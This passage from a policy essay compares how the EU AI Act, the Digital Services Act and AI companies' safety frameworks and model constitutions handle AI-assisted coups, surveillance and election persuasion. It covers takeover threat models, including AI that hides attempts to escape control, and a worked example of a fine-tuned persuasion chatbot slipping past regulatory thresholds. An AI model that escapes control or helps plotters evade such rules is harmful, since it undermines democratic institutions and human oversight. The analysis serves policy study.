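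None of these frameworks has a threshold for helping someone seize power, though the idea of testing for such an ability dates back to at least 2023. That year, *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, by Toby Shevlane of Google DeepMind and colleagues, listed political strategy among nine dangerous abilities, along with hacking, deception and persuasion.

TakeOverBench's *AI takes over using persuasion and manipulation* describes an AI that combines communication, social engineering and long-term planning to take control. It claims that such takeovers become possible once AI has the dangerous abilities it lists. Considering abilities together corrects a weakness of separate thresholds, because a model could fall just short of the limits for both hacking and persuasion and still be useful in a plot that needs both. But test scores alone can't show that a takeover is possible, because that also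 depends on the defenses the AI meets and on whether people help it.

OpenAI's tiers for loss of control also combine abilities, and the top tier requires general ability. A model at that tier outperforms the best human experts at most complex projects and can hide attempts to escape control. An AI that was brilliant at hacking but had poor judgment, like the one Taylor worries about, might never reach that tier, even though it could do serious damage in a hopeless attempt to take power. OpenAI says these tiers are exploratory, except for the part about AI improving itself.

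Anthropic comes closest to addressing a takeover by insiders. One of its thresholds covers AI that could automate the work of top research teams in fields where fast progress might cause "rapid disruptions to the global balance of power", such as weapons and robotics. Once a developer has such AI, Anthropic recommends controls that would stop even the chief executive from using it to cause a catastrophe. Davidson and colleagues had called for similar protections.

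But the recommendation has large gaps. Anthropic says it can't commit to following the recommendation unless other companies do too. For now, the company tests only for the automation of AI research. It would consider the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if automation had roughly doubled the pace of AI progress. A model much weaker than that could help a chief executive plan a coup. Anthropic also uses "catastrophic" for dangers such as existential threats or the destabilization of global systems, which might not include the fall of one mid-sized democracy.

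Google requires less. It thinks background checks, access restrictions and similar measures are enough to prevent misuse by its own staff. Its process for preventing misuse of a dangerous ability applies when it releases a model to outsiders, not when employees use the model internally. This suits a company worried about terrorists among its customers but offers little protection against misuse by its own executives.

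Companies and lawmakers also measure harm in ways that can exclude a coup. OpenAI's examples of severe harm are incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in losses, figures that come from California's law. Most coup attempts are bloodless, and a successful one might meet neither condition.

### Rules based on use

The AI Act also restricts certain uses of AI, however narrow the system is. Since February 2, 2025, it has banned systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions and cause significant harm. It has also banned systems that infer people's political opinions from biometric data such as their faces, and systems that collect images of faces indiscriminately from the internet to build recognition databases. Police may use live face recognition in public only for a few purposes, such as finding a missing person or preventing a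 terrorist attack.

Other uses are legal but "high-risk", so developers must manage the risks, keep records and make human oversight possible. High-risk systems include those for policing, courts, deciding who gets public benefits, and influencing elections or how people vote. The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest.

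A law that regulates AI by its uses must still define AI. The EU's AI Act excludes programs that only carry out rules written entirely by people. A program like the one that scored Dutch parents for fraud risk would probably count as AI, but Robodebt's formula for averaging income probably would not, despite the harm it did.

The Act's largest gap is that it doesn't apply to systems used only for military, defense or national security purposes. An army could buy drones that obey one person, or an intelligence agency could use AI to search for a president's opponents, without breaking it. Even where the Act does apply, the government that breaks the rules may also be responsible for enforcing them. In March 2025 Hungary's parliament banned Pride marches and allowed police to identify participants with face recognition. Critics argued that using face recognition this way would violate the Act.

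Feeds come under another European law, the Digital Services Act. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU have to assess and reduce the risks they pose to elections, including risks from their ranking programs. These duties depend on how many people a system reaches, which is a better sign of a feed's political danger than how general the system is. The Commission opened an investigation of TikTok under this law in December 2024, after Romania annulled its election.

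AI companies also restrict use through the behavior they train into their models. In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution, a description of the character and conduct it wants from Claude. Like much of the research on coups, it starts from the fact that people who seize power illegitimately have always needed many others to cooperate. Anthropic wants Claude to see itself as one of these "many hands" and refuse to help, even if Anthropic asks. To judge whether a bid for power is legitimate, Claude should consider whether it relies on fraud or coercion, whether courts and elections can still check it, and whether it depends on secrecy.

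In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, a similar document, OpenAI ruled out using its models for mass surveillance or for "eroding participation in civic processes". It also told the models not to tailor political persuasion to particular people or groups, but allowed them to write persuasive political material for a general audience. The experiments suggest that this rule makes the models only slightly less persuasive, since tailoring added less than one point.

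A rule of this kind could stop a plotter whom no law reaches, including a president or the head of an AI company. The rule works only if the model is general enough to recognize what it is being asked to do and nobody retrains it. Anthropic's constitution also covers only the company's mainline models and allows for specialized ones that don't fully fit it.

The table compares how all these rules treat the main threats.

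| Threat | Rules based on generality | Company ability thresholds | Rules based on use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police face recognition | Not covered | None | EU limits on live use in public |
| Military drones in a coup | Not covered | None | Exempt from the AI Act |
| Ranking of social media feeds | Not covered | None | Digital Services Act, for the largest platforms |
| Hacking with a leading model | Covered | The most developed thresholds | Criminal law and the model's own refusals |
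| Chatbots that influence voters | Covered if the model is large enough | Exploratory or missing | EU high-risk list |
| Benefits software with a fixed formula | Not covered | None | Probably outside the AI Act |
| An AI company's leader planning a coup | Cover the model but not the plot | Only Anthropic's recommendation on insiders | The model's own refusals |

### A small model that only persuades

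Suppose a campaign consultant in an EU country downloads Llama 3.1 8B and trains it further to win votes for one candidate. The resulting chatbot argues with voters and refuses every other request.

The original model is general-purpose under the Commission's guidelines, which set a guideline figure of 10^23 training calculations. It is far below the threshold for systemic risk, so its developer doesn't have to assess what it could do to an election. The consultant would take on a general-purpose developer's duties only by using more than about a third of the original computing power, or 2.4 × 10^23 calculations. If the training data were 56,283 conversations, as many as Hackenburg and colleagues collected, and each had 2,000 tokens, one pass through them would take

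6 × (8 × 10^9) × (56,283 × 2,000) = 5.4 × 10^18.

The consultant could repeat this 40,000 times without reaching the limit. The Bletchley Declaration's signatories might have considered the chatbot dangerous narrow AI if it persuaded as well as the most advanced models, but the declaration imposes no duties.

Thresholds based on ability could in principle cover the chatbot, because its lack of other skills wouldn't matter. But the consultant has no safety framework, and the companies' frameworks apply only to their own models. Even if Google had built the chatbot, Google's threshold might not cover it. A shift of two to four points among the other candidate's likely voters, as in the American experiment, could decide a close election, but it is unclear whether Google would call that shift substantial.

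The high-risk list fits the case almost exactly, since the consultant built the chatbot to influence votes. The chatbot's small size and narrow purpose make no difference. The consultant could still use it if they managed the risks and kept the required records, just as campaigns can use human canvassers. The ban on manipulation would apply only if the chatbot deceived people or undermined their judgment in ways that caused significant harm.

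The consultant might also avoid the high-risk rules by having the AI write for canvassers instead of voters. The Act exempts campaign tools whose output does not reach people directly, such as software for planning and organizing. It is debatable whether this exemption covers an AI that tells a canvasser what to say next, as Kokotajlo imagined, because the voter would hear the AI's words, but from a human. A foreign government running the chatbot in secret would probably ignore the rules, and investigators would have to find the chatbot before anyone could enforce them.

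### When generality is worth asking about

Lawmakers need some rules for general-purpose models because they can't predict every use. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared, and organized it around specific uses of AI. Lawmakers later had to add rules for models that could have thousands of uses. Regulators can also use generality to judge where a single inspection will do the most good. A flaw or hidden loyalty in one widely used model could affect an army, a tax office and a newspaper at once, while a flaw in a drone's guidance program affects only the drones that run it.

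The distinction is misleading when officials treat narrow AI as harmless or expect the danger to begin with AGI. *People must remain in control of the future*, which Altman and Brockman published with OpenAI on November 30, 2026, proposes limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Such limits could help prevent AI from taking power for itself, but they would do less to restrain a president with obedient drones or a company that used a chatbot with modest capabilities to influence half the electorate.

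In those cases, who controls the machines matters more than how general they are. Lawmakers could regulate control directly, for example by forbidding any one official to command more than a fixed share of a country's armed machines and having the legislature's own inspectors check. Such a law would apply to a drone with a $50 guidance module as well as to one directed by a model like Astra.
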